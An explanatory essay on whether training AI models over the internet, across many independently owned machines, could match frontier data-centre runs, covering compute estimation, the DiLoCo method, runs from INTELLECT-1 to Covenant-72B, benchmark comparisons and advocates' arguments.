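# When internet-distributed training could match frontier AI training runs

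## What is being compared: training compute, frontier runs and training over the internet

Internet-distributed training means training one AI model on computers at many sites, usually with different owners, over ordinary internet links. A frontier run is a training run that produces one of the most capable models of its time. Frontier runs take place in data centres where one company runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips side by side. The largest internet-distributed runs so far have been about a thousandth of the size of the largest frontier runs, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models.

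Whether that gap closes matters to governments. Some laws impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Officials can track that computation fairly easily when it happens in a few very large buildings, but tracking it across thousands of scattered machines would be harder.

### Counting the computation

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words), and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. A single multiplication or addition of numbers with fractional parts is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The similar-looking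 unit FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running the model forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, but this is small for large models. In "mixture-of-experts" models, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the parameter count in the formula should include only those.

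One example is INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners trained over the internet in the autumn of 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes the run in unusual detail. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion, or 6e22 FLOP (6 followed by 22 zeros).

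One can also count from the hardware side, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they achieved. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 of Nvidia's H100 chips at once, over 42 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the run achieved somewhat under 40 per cent of that. If all 112 chips had worked from the first day to the last, the total would have come to about 1.5e23 FLOP. The run in fact began with four nodes of eight chips each and reached fourteen only later, so a total well below that ceiling is what one would expect. (A node is one participating site, anything from a single home graphics card to a server with eight data-centre chips.)

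The European Commission accepts both methods for working out whether a model falls under the EU's AI Act. They are set out in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission accepts any other method that is accurate to within 30 per cent. One of the annex's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5e22 FLOP. INTELLECT-1, a record for training over the internet, used slightly less compute than this fairly small conventional model.

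### Why the nodes must exchange updates

The simplest way to divide a training run among many machines is data parallelism. Each machine, or node, holds a complete copy of the model and uses its share of each batch of text to compute a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing which direction to adjust it. The nodes then average their gradients and all apply the same change, which keeps the copies identical. Without this exchange, the nodes would produce many different, poorly trained models.

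The nodes must exchange the gradient at every step, and it contains one number for each of the model's parameters. They must also wait for the slowest node. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a single bottleneck leaves all the other chips idle until it clears.

Inside a data centre this is manageable, because the cables are very fast. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), gives more than 200 gigabits per second for InfiniBand, a common type of data-centre network, and Jaghouar and colleagues give up to 3.2 terabits. The links between INTELLECT-1's sites ran at 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, and a typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits. The table below shows how long one plain exchange of INTELLECT-1's gradients would take at those speeds,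 at 32 bits per parameter and counting both sending and receiving.

| Link | Speed | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre network (InfiniBand) | 0.2–3.2 Tb/s | 0.2–3 seconds |
| Fast business internet line | 10 Gb/s | about 1 minute |
| Links between INTELLECT-1's sites | 0.5–4 Gb/s | 3–21 minutes |
| Home upload | 60 Mb/s | about 3 hours |

For comparison, each step of INTELLECT-1's training took about 23 seconds of computing. Plain data parallelism over the internet would therefore have left the chips idle most of the time, even on the best available links.

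Larger models make this much worse. Epoch AI considers a model like DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which implies about 235,000 updates. At 60 megabits per second, a node would need about 8 days to send and receive each update, so data transfer alone would take about 5,000 years.

### DiLoCo: exchanging updates less often

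No plausible improvement in home broadband would close a gap that large. The solution is to exchange updates less often, and most internet-distributed runs build on a method for doing this called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) developed it at Google DeepMind from an older technique called federated averaging. It works as follows.

1. Every node receives a copy of the current shared model.
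2. Each node trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for a fixed number of steps. Douillard and colleagues mostly used 500. These are the inner steps, and they are ordinary training.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is the pseudo-gradient, the net change since the last synchronisation.
4. The nodes send their pseudo-gradients and average them.
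5. A second optimiser (an optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a change of parameters) uses the average to update the shared model. This is the outer step.
6. The updated model goes back to all the nodes, and the cycle starts again.

In symbols, if θ is the shared model at the start of a round, θᵢ is node i's copy at the end of it and there are k nodes, the averaged pseudo-gradient is

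Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

and the new shared model is whatever the outer optimiser makes of θ and Δ. The simplest choice would be to subtract Δ from θ, which amounts to replacing the shared model with the average of the nodes' copies. Douillard and colleagues found that this did poorly. They got the best results with Nesterov momentum, a rule that carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. At the other extreme, with one inner step per round and the plainest optimiser inside, DiLoCo turns back into ordinary data parallelism. The number of inner steps is thus a dial between frequent and rare communication.

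It isn't obvious that this should work, since the copies can diverge during the 500 steps. In the main experiment, with eight nodes and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data and computation reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much. Increasing the number of inner steps from 50 to 1,000 raised DiLoCo's perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. A single model that used the same computation to take eight times as many steps in sequence did better, reaching 14.72, but took eight times as long. The largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. DiLoCo also loses efficiency as the number of nodes grows.

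INTELLECT-1 tested the method on a model 25 times larger than that. Its developers chose a cautious 100 inner steps and shrank each number sent from 32 bits to 8, which together cut traffic 400-fold. The nodes trained for 38 minutes between exchanges. A typical exchange took 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread over three continents. Compute utilisation (the share of time that nodes spend training rather than waiting for data transfers) was therefore 96 per cent within the United States and 83 per cent across the three continents. The whole run took about 93,000 steps, so it needed fewer than a thousand exchanges.

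With 500 inner steps, the transfer time in the 5,000-year example falls to about ten years, and sending 8-bit numbers would cut it to two or three. Training a 671-billion-parameter model over home broadband would still need further techniques.

Like the older method, basic DiLoCo still requires all the nodes to finish a round before any can start the next. Google's newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), removes this requirement. A central program collects updates piece by piece and goes ahead once a minimum number of nodes have reported, while the nodes carry on training. It gives more weight to nodes that have processed more text. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that failed at random, a system split into eight independent groups was productive 80 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a single group that could shrink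 and regrow around failures. Google designed this version for breakdowns in data centres like its own. Home computers that switch off without warning pose a similar problem, but the simulation did not cover them.

### Three kinds of distributed training

People use "decentralised training" for at least three arrangements, and an argument about one of them often doesn't carry over to the others.

The largest-scale arrangement is a single company linking its own data centres by dedicated fibre. GeekWire reports that Microsoft has joined sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, so that they can work on the same training run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run across 23 sites in the eastern United States on a 4,800-kilometre fibre loop. The links would carry 6 petabits per second, about 100 million times the speed of a home upload.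 They could synchronise a model of 72 trillion parameters in under a quarter of a second at every step, without DiLoCo. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Distance alone is evidently a minor obstacle. Low-capacity connections slow training over the internet, and a rich company can buy better ones.

INTELLECT-1 belongs to a second kind, in which small data centres with different owners pool their machines over the internet. Thirty independent contributors supplied its chips, from up to eight data centres in North America, Europe and Asia. Each node was a server that could hold and train the entire model, and its connection was slow for a data centre but fast by ordinary standards.

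Home computers are harder to use because their upload links are even slower and their graphics cards have less memory. Plain DiLoCo gives every node a full copy of the model, and a large model does not fit on a consumer card. The alternative is to split the model so that each computer holds only a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. These results have to be sent at every training step, but the start-up Pluralis Research found ways to compress them heavily and has trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters through a volunteer network.

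Dong and colleagues distinguish only between "organizational" and "community-driven" training, and count both small data centres and volunteers as community-driven. That distinction is the one that matters for catching up with the frontier. A company that trains over its own fibre is building a frontier run in a different way, and regulators know whom to contact. Small data centres and home computers might reach the frontier without any single large owner, so "internet-distributed training" here means training on those two. We still treat them separately, because a server with eight H100s and a gaming PC provide very different amounts of computation, and the numbers of each available are very different.

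### How fast the frontier is moving

Frontier training runs are growing as well as internet-distributed ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates last updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold over the whole period. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP, roughly 8,000 times what INTELLECT-1 used.

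Another widely cited figure, that training compute grows "four to five times a year", comes from an earlier Epoch AI analysis of models released between 2010 and May 2024. Compute grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018 for models that ranked among the ten largest of their time, and about fivefold a year after mid-2020 for the largest language models, though the second estimate has a wide margin of error. Over five years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and fivefold growth by about 3,000. Many of the underlying compute totals are estimates, including those for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI's own team made.

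Either way, internet-distributed runs have to grow more than four or five times a year before the gap narrows at all.

### What would count as matching the frontier

"Matching the frontier" could mean that an internet-distributed run uses as much training compute as the largest run in a data centre. This sense is closest to the law, since legal thresholds are set in FLOP, and Epoch AI uses it when it estimates that the two differ by a factor of about a thousand.

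It could also mean equal throughput, in FLOP/s, where the gap is smaller. At the end of 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest active network it could find, Covenant AI's Templar, was running at 9e17 FLOP/s. A frontier data centre such as Microsoft's in Atlanta could train at about 3e20 FLOP/s, some 300 times faster. Compute is throughput multiplied by time, so a slow network can in principle make up the difference by running for longer. But Epoch AI estimates that training runs stop making economic sense at about nine months, because a developer who starts later, with better chips and methods, will get better results. In nine months a network at Templar's speed would perform about 2e25 FLOP. It would need nearly 18 years to equal Grok 4's training compute, which is too long even for volunteers, who might be more patient than companies.

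Most people who worry about dangerous models, or hope for open ones, care more about what a model can do than about either of these. INTELLECT-1 would score around 98 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many test results into one scale. That is close to the score of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small conventional model of about the same date and training compute, so in this case compute was a fair guide to capability.

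Training compute is a worse guide to capability over longer periods, because training methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that they become about three times as efficient each year, with a plausible range of two to six. If that rate held and the improvements worked as well over the internet as in a data centre, better methods alone would close a thousandfold gap in compute in a little over six years. The resulting model would match the best model from six years earlier. Matching the best model of its own time is much harder, because frontier developers benefit from the same improvements and keep adding chips.

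## How large internet-distributed training runs have been, from 2020 to 2026

The largest known internet-distributed run is Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters that finished training in early 2026. It took about 4.8e23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and roughly a thousandth of the total for Grok 4. The table below compares it with the main runs before and after it. Most of the FLOP figures come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, but those for the early volunteer projects and Pluralis's 8B model come from Epoch AI's estimates. In a whitelisted run the organisers approve each participant, while a permissionless run is open to anyone with suitable hardware. B stands for billion, T stands for trillion, and dashes mark unknown values.

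| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Entry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early volunteer projects | 2020–21 | — | — | About 1e17–1e18 in 2020 | Volunteers (40 in one project) | — | Small working models |
| INTELLECT-1 | Autumn 2024 | 10B | 1T | 6e22 | 30 contributors, up to 14 nodes | Whitelisted | Completed |
| Pluralis 8B | 2025 | 8B | — | 6e22 or more | — | — | Completed |
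| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40B | 1.2T | 2.9e23 | — | Whitelisted | Ended as a proof of concept |
| Pluralis 7.5B | 2025 | 7.5B | — | — | Over 1,700 consumer graphics cards | Permissionless | Completed |
| Covenant-72B | September 2025 to early 2026 | 72B | 1.1T | 4.8e23 | 16.9 at a time on average, at least 70 in all | Permissionless | Completed |
| Chutes 176B | May–June 2026 | 176B | — | — | 4 nodes | — | Feasibility test |
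| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100B | 1.1B | 6.6e20 | 48 single-chip nodes | One operator | Stopped after about 2 days |
| Teutonic-I | June–August 2026 | 8.6B | — | — | Competitors working in turn | Permissionless | Completed |
| Crowd-v1 | August 2026 | 0.66B | None at release | None at release | Home computers | — | Untrained at release |

### From volunteers to INTELLECT-1

Researchers' first attempts at training over the internet used volunteers' machines. Epoch AI's list of early work includes Learning@home, a 2020 proposal by Ryabinin and Gusev to give the separate parts, or "experts", of a mixture-of-experts model to different volunteers. In 2021 Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues reported training a small Bengali language model with 40 participants. The open-source library Hivemind also dates from this period. James Snewin of Pluralis recalls in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*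 that it supported only ALBERT, a compact language model from Google, at first.

Compute totals for these projects are hard to find, but the size of the early runs can be estimated from later growth. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, when they used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP. This implies that the largest runs in 2020 used about 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could perform in less than an hour. Growth rates measured from 2020 therefore start from a very small base.

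INTELLECT-1 was the first internet-distributed run to reach the size of a small commercial model. Prime Intellect wrote in its *INTELLECT-1 release* that the model was ten times larger than the one in its previous research, so the earlier model had about a billion parameters and INTELLECT-1 about 10 billion. When the run ended, Jack Clark (2024), in *Import AI 393*, called it the largest public distributed training run in the world. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought it mattered for policy because many proposals assume frontier training will stay in a few large clusters.

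INTELLECT-1 was less open than "community-driven" suggests. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, members of the public could contribute only by paying around $20 an hour to rent H100s that Prime Intellect had selected, through the company's own platform. The run showed that training could work across three continents, but it left open whether strangers would contribute their own hardware and whether anyone could trust the results they sent back.

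### Psyche and Consilience

Nous Research, a start-up founded in 2023, took a different approach to the same problem. Its DisTrO software compresses updates so heavily that nodes can exchange them at every step, whereas DiLoCo reduces traffic mainly by having nodes exchange updates rarely. DisTrO's first public test, in 2024, trained a model with 15 billion parameters, according to Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*.

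Nous then built a network called Psyche around this software. Programs on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, coordinate the training runs instead of a central server. The first large model trained on the network was Consilience, with 40 billion parameters. The published version was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens of web text and computer code, which comes to about 2.9e23 FLOP, nearly five times INTELLECT-1's total. Although the blockchain is public, only approved participants could join the run.

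Consilience did not become a useful model. Nous Research's undated post *The Next Phase of Psyche* treats the run as a successful test of whether training works over internet connections at this size, and announces a move "from provability to performance". The network was next meant to run a set of smaller experiments on mixing training data and to train Hermes 4, a fine-tuned version of an existing 36-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Neither project calls for more compute than Consilience did.

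Nous has since become better known for something else. The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* describes a company whose main draw in 2026 is Hermes, an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer and has about 214,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Psyche does not seem to have produced a larger pretraining run since Consilience. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and it usually takes most of the compute.)

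### Pluralis and the consumer graphics card

Pluralis Research has trained two notable models by splitting them into stages of a few layers each. Epoch AI counts the first, with 8 billion parameters, among the three largest internet-distributed runs up to December 2025, in the range of 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP. For a model of that size, even 6e22 FLOP implies training on about 1.25 trillion tokens.

The second, with 7.5 billion parameters, is better evidence about home computers, because Pluralis opened the run to the public and it used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards. Snewin describes how it worked. Several computers, called workers, hold each stage of the model. Other machines, called trainers, store the layout of the whole network and pass each batch of text through one worker per stage, then pass the corrections back the same way. If a worker disappears, the trainer sends the batch to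 another one holding the same layers. Workers within a stage also periodically average their gradients, as in ordinary data parallelism.

Snewin acknowledges many problems. The cards differed greatly in speed. An Nvidia 3090, a high-end gaming card, processed a batch in about 0.05 seconds, while an older T4 took about 0.3. The trainers at first gave new arrivals work immediately to measure their speed, so slow machines that kept joining and leaving took work from fast ones and slowed the whole network. Pluralis fixed this by moving newcomers to the back of the queue. Averaging often failed because a worker dropped out halfway through, and some workers averaged with only a tenth of their peers. Pluralis carried on because repeating every failed round would have taken too long. The workers' copies therefore drifted apart, and the software pulled them back together by averaging a small sample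 of the parameters every five steps.

Joining was also slow, because a newcomer had to download 2.4 gigabytes for each layer it would hold. It could start work with a copy up to five rounds out of date. Protection against cheating was weak, because the software checked that participants were running the right code but not that their results were correct. Snewin lists better verification as future work.

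Still, the network trained the model. Without a token count, it is unclear how much compute that took, but the hardware gives a sense of scale. At the speed Snewin quotes for a 3090, 1,700 of them would have a theoretical peak of about 6e16 FLOP/s, equal to that of about 60 H100s. This comparison is rough because graphics cards run faster when they use less precise numbers. INTELLECT-1 had nearly twice as many H100s, in 14 nodes.

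### INTELLECT-2 and asynchronous reinforcement learning

People have moved reinforcement learning onto the internet as well as pretraining. It comes after pretraining, once a model can already handle language, and developers use it mainly to improve reasoning. In a typical scheme, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and an automatic check scores each one. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The process repeats with the updated model writing the next group.

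Synchronous reinforcement learning would be slow over the internet, because every machine would have to wait for the updated model before writing more attempts. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the remote machines keep writing attempts with a slightly old version of the model, often two to five updates behind, while they download the newer one. A central group of machines collects the attempts and updates the model. The remote machines send back mostly text and never need to exchange gradients with one another.

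Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2 in 2025, with more than 800 nodes according to Epoch AI. It also discarded every group in which all the attempts had the same score, because the software learns only from differences in score within a group. The nodes therefore had to write more attempts for each update, and writing ended up using four times as much compute as updating. That suits a scattered network well, because writing is easier to distribute than updating.

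The table omits INTELLECT-2 because its compute isn't comparable with that of the other runs. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Including the compute used to train QwQ-32B would count data-centre work as internet-distributed training, while excluding it would compare a finishing stage with whole training runs. INTELLECT-2 used an impressive number of nodes, but writing attempts is a much easier job for nodes than jointly training a model from scratch. Prime Intellect returned to a centralised cluster for its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3.

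### Covenant-72B

The current record is a 70-billion-parameter-class run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for work on AI projects. Bittensor consists of "subnets", each with its own task and payment rules. The company Covenant AI ran Subnet 3, under the name Templar, and used it to train language models. The TAO Daily, a news site that follows Bittensor, reported the run's launch on 16 September 2025 and its completion in early 2026, in *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B*.

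*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run. Each participant, or peer, needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the generation after the H100. Each peer held a complete copy of the model and trained it alone for 30 steps at a time, using a variant of DiLoCo with much heavier compression. The organisers accepted updates from at most 20 peers per round, and from 16.9 on average. At least 70 different peers contributed, and the true number may be higher because the count relies on account numbers that can pass from one peer to another.

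Since anyone could join and the network paid for contributions, some people would naturally try to get paid for doing nothing. Covenant AI guarded against this with a program called Gauntlet:

1. Each peer uploads its pseudo-gradient to an online storage service.
2. A validator runs quick checks on all the uploads, for example on whether the peer's copy of the model is in step with everyone else's.
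3. For a sample of the peers, the validator applies the proposed change to the model and measures how much better the model then predicts a small amount of text.
4. It makes this measurement both on text assigned to that peer and on other text. A peer whose change helps more with other text than with its own has probably copied someone, and receives a negative score.
5. The best-scoring updates go into the average. The software first scales them against the median size, so that one abnormally large update cannot swamp the rest.

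A running ranking of the peers reduces the effect of luck in single rounds. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs accepted, so the network had a few replacements at hand when a peer left. Control was less distributed than the work, because the validator decided whose updates counted and every update passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare.

Fewer peers joined the run than the developers had expected, so about halfway through they extended the training schedule to reach the intended number of tokens. When progress later began to stall, they restored it by reducing the outer step size. For the final phase of about 14 billion tokens, they switched from ordinary web text to a better mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics.

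The record run averaged 16.9 peers with eight B200s each, or about 135 chips in total, while frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands. Steffen Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos runs a rival project on Bittensor, estimates in *Orion-100B* that the eight B200s required of each peer cost about $50 an hour to rent. Cruz grants that no one needed permission to join the run, but points out that almost no one could afford to.

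The published details imply that the network ran at roughly 7e16 FLOP/s with 16.9 peers. In each round of about 21 minutes, a peer processed 30 batches of 192 passages, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 11.8 million tokens. Epoch AI's estimate for Templar in December 2025, during the run, was 9e17 FLOP/s, some 13 times higher. At Epoch AI's estimated speed, the whole run would have taken six days, but it took more than four months. The estimate is close to the peak speed of 200 B200s using 8-bit numbers, so it probably reflects the network's capacity rather than its actual speed. If so, a frontier data centre was about 4,000 times faster than Templar, not 300 times, and nine months at Templar's actual speed would yield less than 2e24 FLOP.

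### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues used the same software to test Covenant-72B, two other internet-distributed models and three models from data centres. MMLU consists of exam questions in dozens of subjects, and the other tests cover school science, everyday physical knowledge and common-sense reading. The scores are percentages of correct answers. The training compute figures are calculated with the usual formula from the sizes given in the paper.

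| Model | Where trained | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | PIQA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8e23 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.9 | 81.6 | 44.0 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6e22 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 71.8 | 77.4 | 43.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Consilience | Internet | 2.9e23 | 24.2 | 31.1 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 35.2 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
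| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 8.4e23 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 79.6 | 82.6 | 49.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |
| K2 (65B) | Data centre | 5.5e23 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 48.0 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | 8.4e22 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 44.2 | 76.2 | 69.4 |

Covenant-72B performs at a similar level to the two large data-centre models, LLaMA-2-70B and K2. It beats LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, on MMLU, and was trained with a little over half the compute. But MMLU is one of its better results, and LLaMA-2-70B is ahead on five of the seven tests. K2, an open model close to Covenant-72B in size and training compute, is ahead on four.

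Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in their data, training recipes, number of training tokens and how they split text into tokens. They suspect that these differences, rather than training over the internet, explain why Covenant-72B scores lower on some tests. They may be right, but the same differences could equally explain why it scores higher on others. Its web text came from a newer and more carefully filtered collection than was available to Meta, and the instruction data in its final phase may have helped with exam-style questions. A controlled test would train the same model on the same data in a data centre, but the paper mentions such comparisons only at small scale.

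The developers also made a chat version, outside the distributed run. It scored higher than the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B on following instructions and on competition mathematics, where it got 26.3 per cent. It trailed K2's chat version by 15 points on school-level word problems and by about as much on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have enjoyed using the model in 2023 or 2024 but found it a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

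Consilience has the odd result in the table. It scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would give 25 per cent because each question has four possible answers. It also did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests despite using nearly five times the compute. Lidin and colleagues tested a version from the first Consilience run and describe the project as ongoing, so Nous's method may be capable of better results. Plots of the growth of internet-distributed runs are still likely to include Consilience, despite its poor scores, because it was the largest of its time by FLOP.

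### Since March 2026

No internet-distributed run since Covenant-72B appears to have used more compute. Most projects that have announced record attempts belong to Bittensor and promote themselves heavily, so a large run elsewhere could have attracted less notice.

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network while claiming not to run it, and of cutting off payments to Covenant's subnets, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves replied that he cannot suspend such payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. By leaving, the team behind the largest run lost its network of paid contributors within weeks of publishing the result. Dare promised that Covenant's training work would continue elsewhere.

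In April, The TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reported that Steeves, known online as Const, had rebuilt Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic and promised a model with a trillion parameters. There is no sign that this run took place. By August, Teutonic had used a contest to produce a model with 8.6 billion parameters, marketed as 10B. Each competitor took the current best version of the model, trained it further however they liked, and submitted the result. An evaluator compared the two versions on the same passages of text, and the challenger replaced the current best only if it was better by a clear statistical margin. The contest ran 2,163 of these comparisons in 70 days, and the challenger won 203.

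Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports an average score of 62.3 per cent over 11 tests for its model, against 57.6 for Covenant-72B, which is eight times the size. The developers acknowledge that no one has reproduced these scores and that they have not documented whether test questions leaked into the training data. The method may be a good way to improve a small model, but unlike the training described so far, it does not pool many people's chips into one large run. Only one competitor's work survives each round, more than 90 per cent of the challenges failed, and every competitor needs enough hardware to train the whole model alone.

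Two other Bittensor projects trained larger models than Covenant AI, but only briefly. Macrocosmos, Cruz's company, trained Orion-100B on 48 single A100s, an older Nvidia chip, spread over five data centres in the United States. Cruz calls it the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet, which could be true only by parameter count, and another project had tested a bigger model about a month earlier. Macrocosmos stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run used about 6.6e20 FLOP, roughly 700 times less than Covenant-72B. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, it would have needed nearly four years to train on as many tokens as Covenant-72B.

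Cruz presents Orion-100B as a test of the system, and it has some value as one. Like Pluralis, Macrocosmos splits the model between nodes, so one chip costing $1.25 an hour is enough to take part. But Macrocosmos rented all the chips for this run itself. When it first opened its network to the public in June 2025, aiming to train a 15-billion-parameter model, the system collapsed almost at once under overload and deliberate attacks. Cruz lists mixed hardware, machines that can drop out at short notice, untrusted participants and home computers as steps still to come.

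Chutes, another Bittensor project, demonstrated training of the bigger model, which has 176 billion parameters, across four nodes in May 2026, according to Victor in *Bittensor This Week*. A month later, the model had completed about 140 training steps, according to The TAO Daily's *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again*. INTELLECT-1 was trained for about 93,000 steps. Despite its size, the Chutes model had used little compute by then because it had trained on almost no data.

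Pluralis has meanwhile looked at how contributors could earn money from a model they train together. If any participant can copy the finished model, nobody has to pay for access to it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes a way to prevent copying. The method periodically applies a random mathematical transformation and its inverse to the parameters of neighbouring stages of the model. The two cancel out, so the model behaves as before, but pieces collected at different times no longer fit together. In tests, repairing a model assembled from such pieces took at least 60 per cent of the tokens needed to train it from scratch. The test models had 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, well below the size of models Pluralis has already trained.

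Pluralis's 7.5-billion-parameter model is still the best demonstration of training on home computers alone. CrowdGPT, a newer project that asks people to contribute their own machines, is working at a much smaller scale. Its first model, *Crowd-v1*, has about 658 million parameters, which were still random when it was released in August 2026 for volunteers to train. By a common rule of thumb, a model of this size needs about 13 billion tokens of training, which takes 5e19 FLOP, or roughly one nine-thousandth of the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

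## The case that internet-distributed training will catch up

People who expect internet-distributed training to catch up with the frontier point to the enormous amount of computing hardware that no single company owns, and to how quickly the largest internet-distributed runs have grown since 2020. Most of these people build or finance networks for such runs.

### The advocates' argument

Alexander Long of Pluralis Research states this view most fully in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024). He wrote it a few months before INTELLECT-1, when most people in the field thought training large models over the internet was impractical.

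Long's reply to the usual objection, that home connections are far too slow, is that researchers had already trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters over links of 200 megabits per second. They split the model into stages of a few layers and trained it at about half the normal speed. Epoch AI explains that slow links matter less for larger models, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that each stage has to pass on but quadruples the computation. Long is not much worried about memory either, since a single layer of Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, takes up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card.

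Long thinks a scattered network could compete on price, since home computers need no cooling plant and can sit wherever electricity is cheap. But his case doesn't depend on being cheaper. He argues that users switch easily to whichever model is best, so even an expensive training run would pay for itself if it produced the best model. More computation has so far produced better models, and he believes an open network could assemble several orders of magnitude more computing power than any company.

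Long's evidence is Bitcoin, whose miners used about 17 gigawatts of power on average in 2022. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use about 0.24 gigawatts, roughly one-seventieth as much. Long compares watts because mining involves no floating-point arithmetic, which also means that the miners' machines would be no use for training. But Bitcoin does show that people will install hardware on an enormous scale if a network pays them to. The comparison has become less favourable since 2024, because the largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI.

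Long accepts that volunteers alone have never come close to this scale. He expects networks to start with small, useful products, such as image generators adapted to one field, and to grow until they can attempt a large model. The final goal is a publicly owned, uncensored competitor to the few companies that now provide the leading models.

Covenant AI makes a similar case from its own record. Its founder, Sam Dare, presents Covenant-72B as a challenge to the belief that only companies with giant clusters can build frontier AI, according to The TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI's TGIF*. The company's first notable model had 1.2 billion parameters and used about 200 graphics cards. Covenant-72B, which came roughly a year later, is 60 times as large.

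Reducing data traffic lets a bigger network train efficiently, but somebody still has to supply the chips. Some supporters of internet-distributed training treat savings in traffic as if they were gains in compute. The TAO Daily's *Anthropic Co-Founder Highlights Covenant AI as Largest Decentralized Training Network* (2026), for example, suggests that DiLoCo's 500-fold saving in traffic, multiplied by the savings from compression, closes much of the thousandfold gap in compute.

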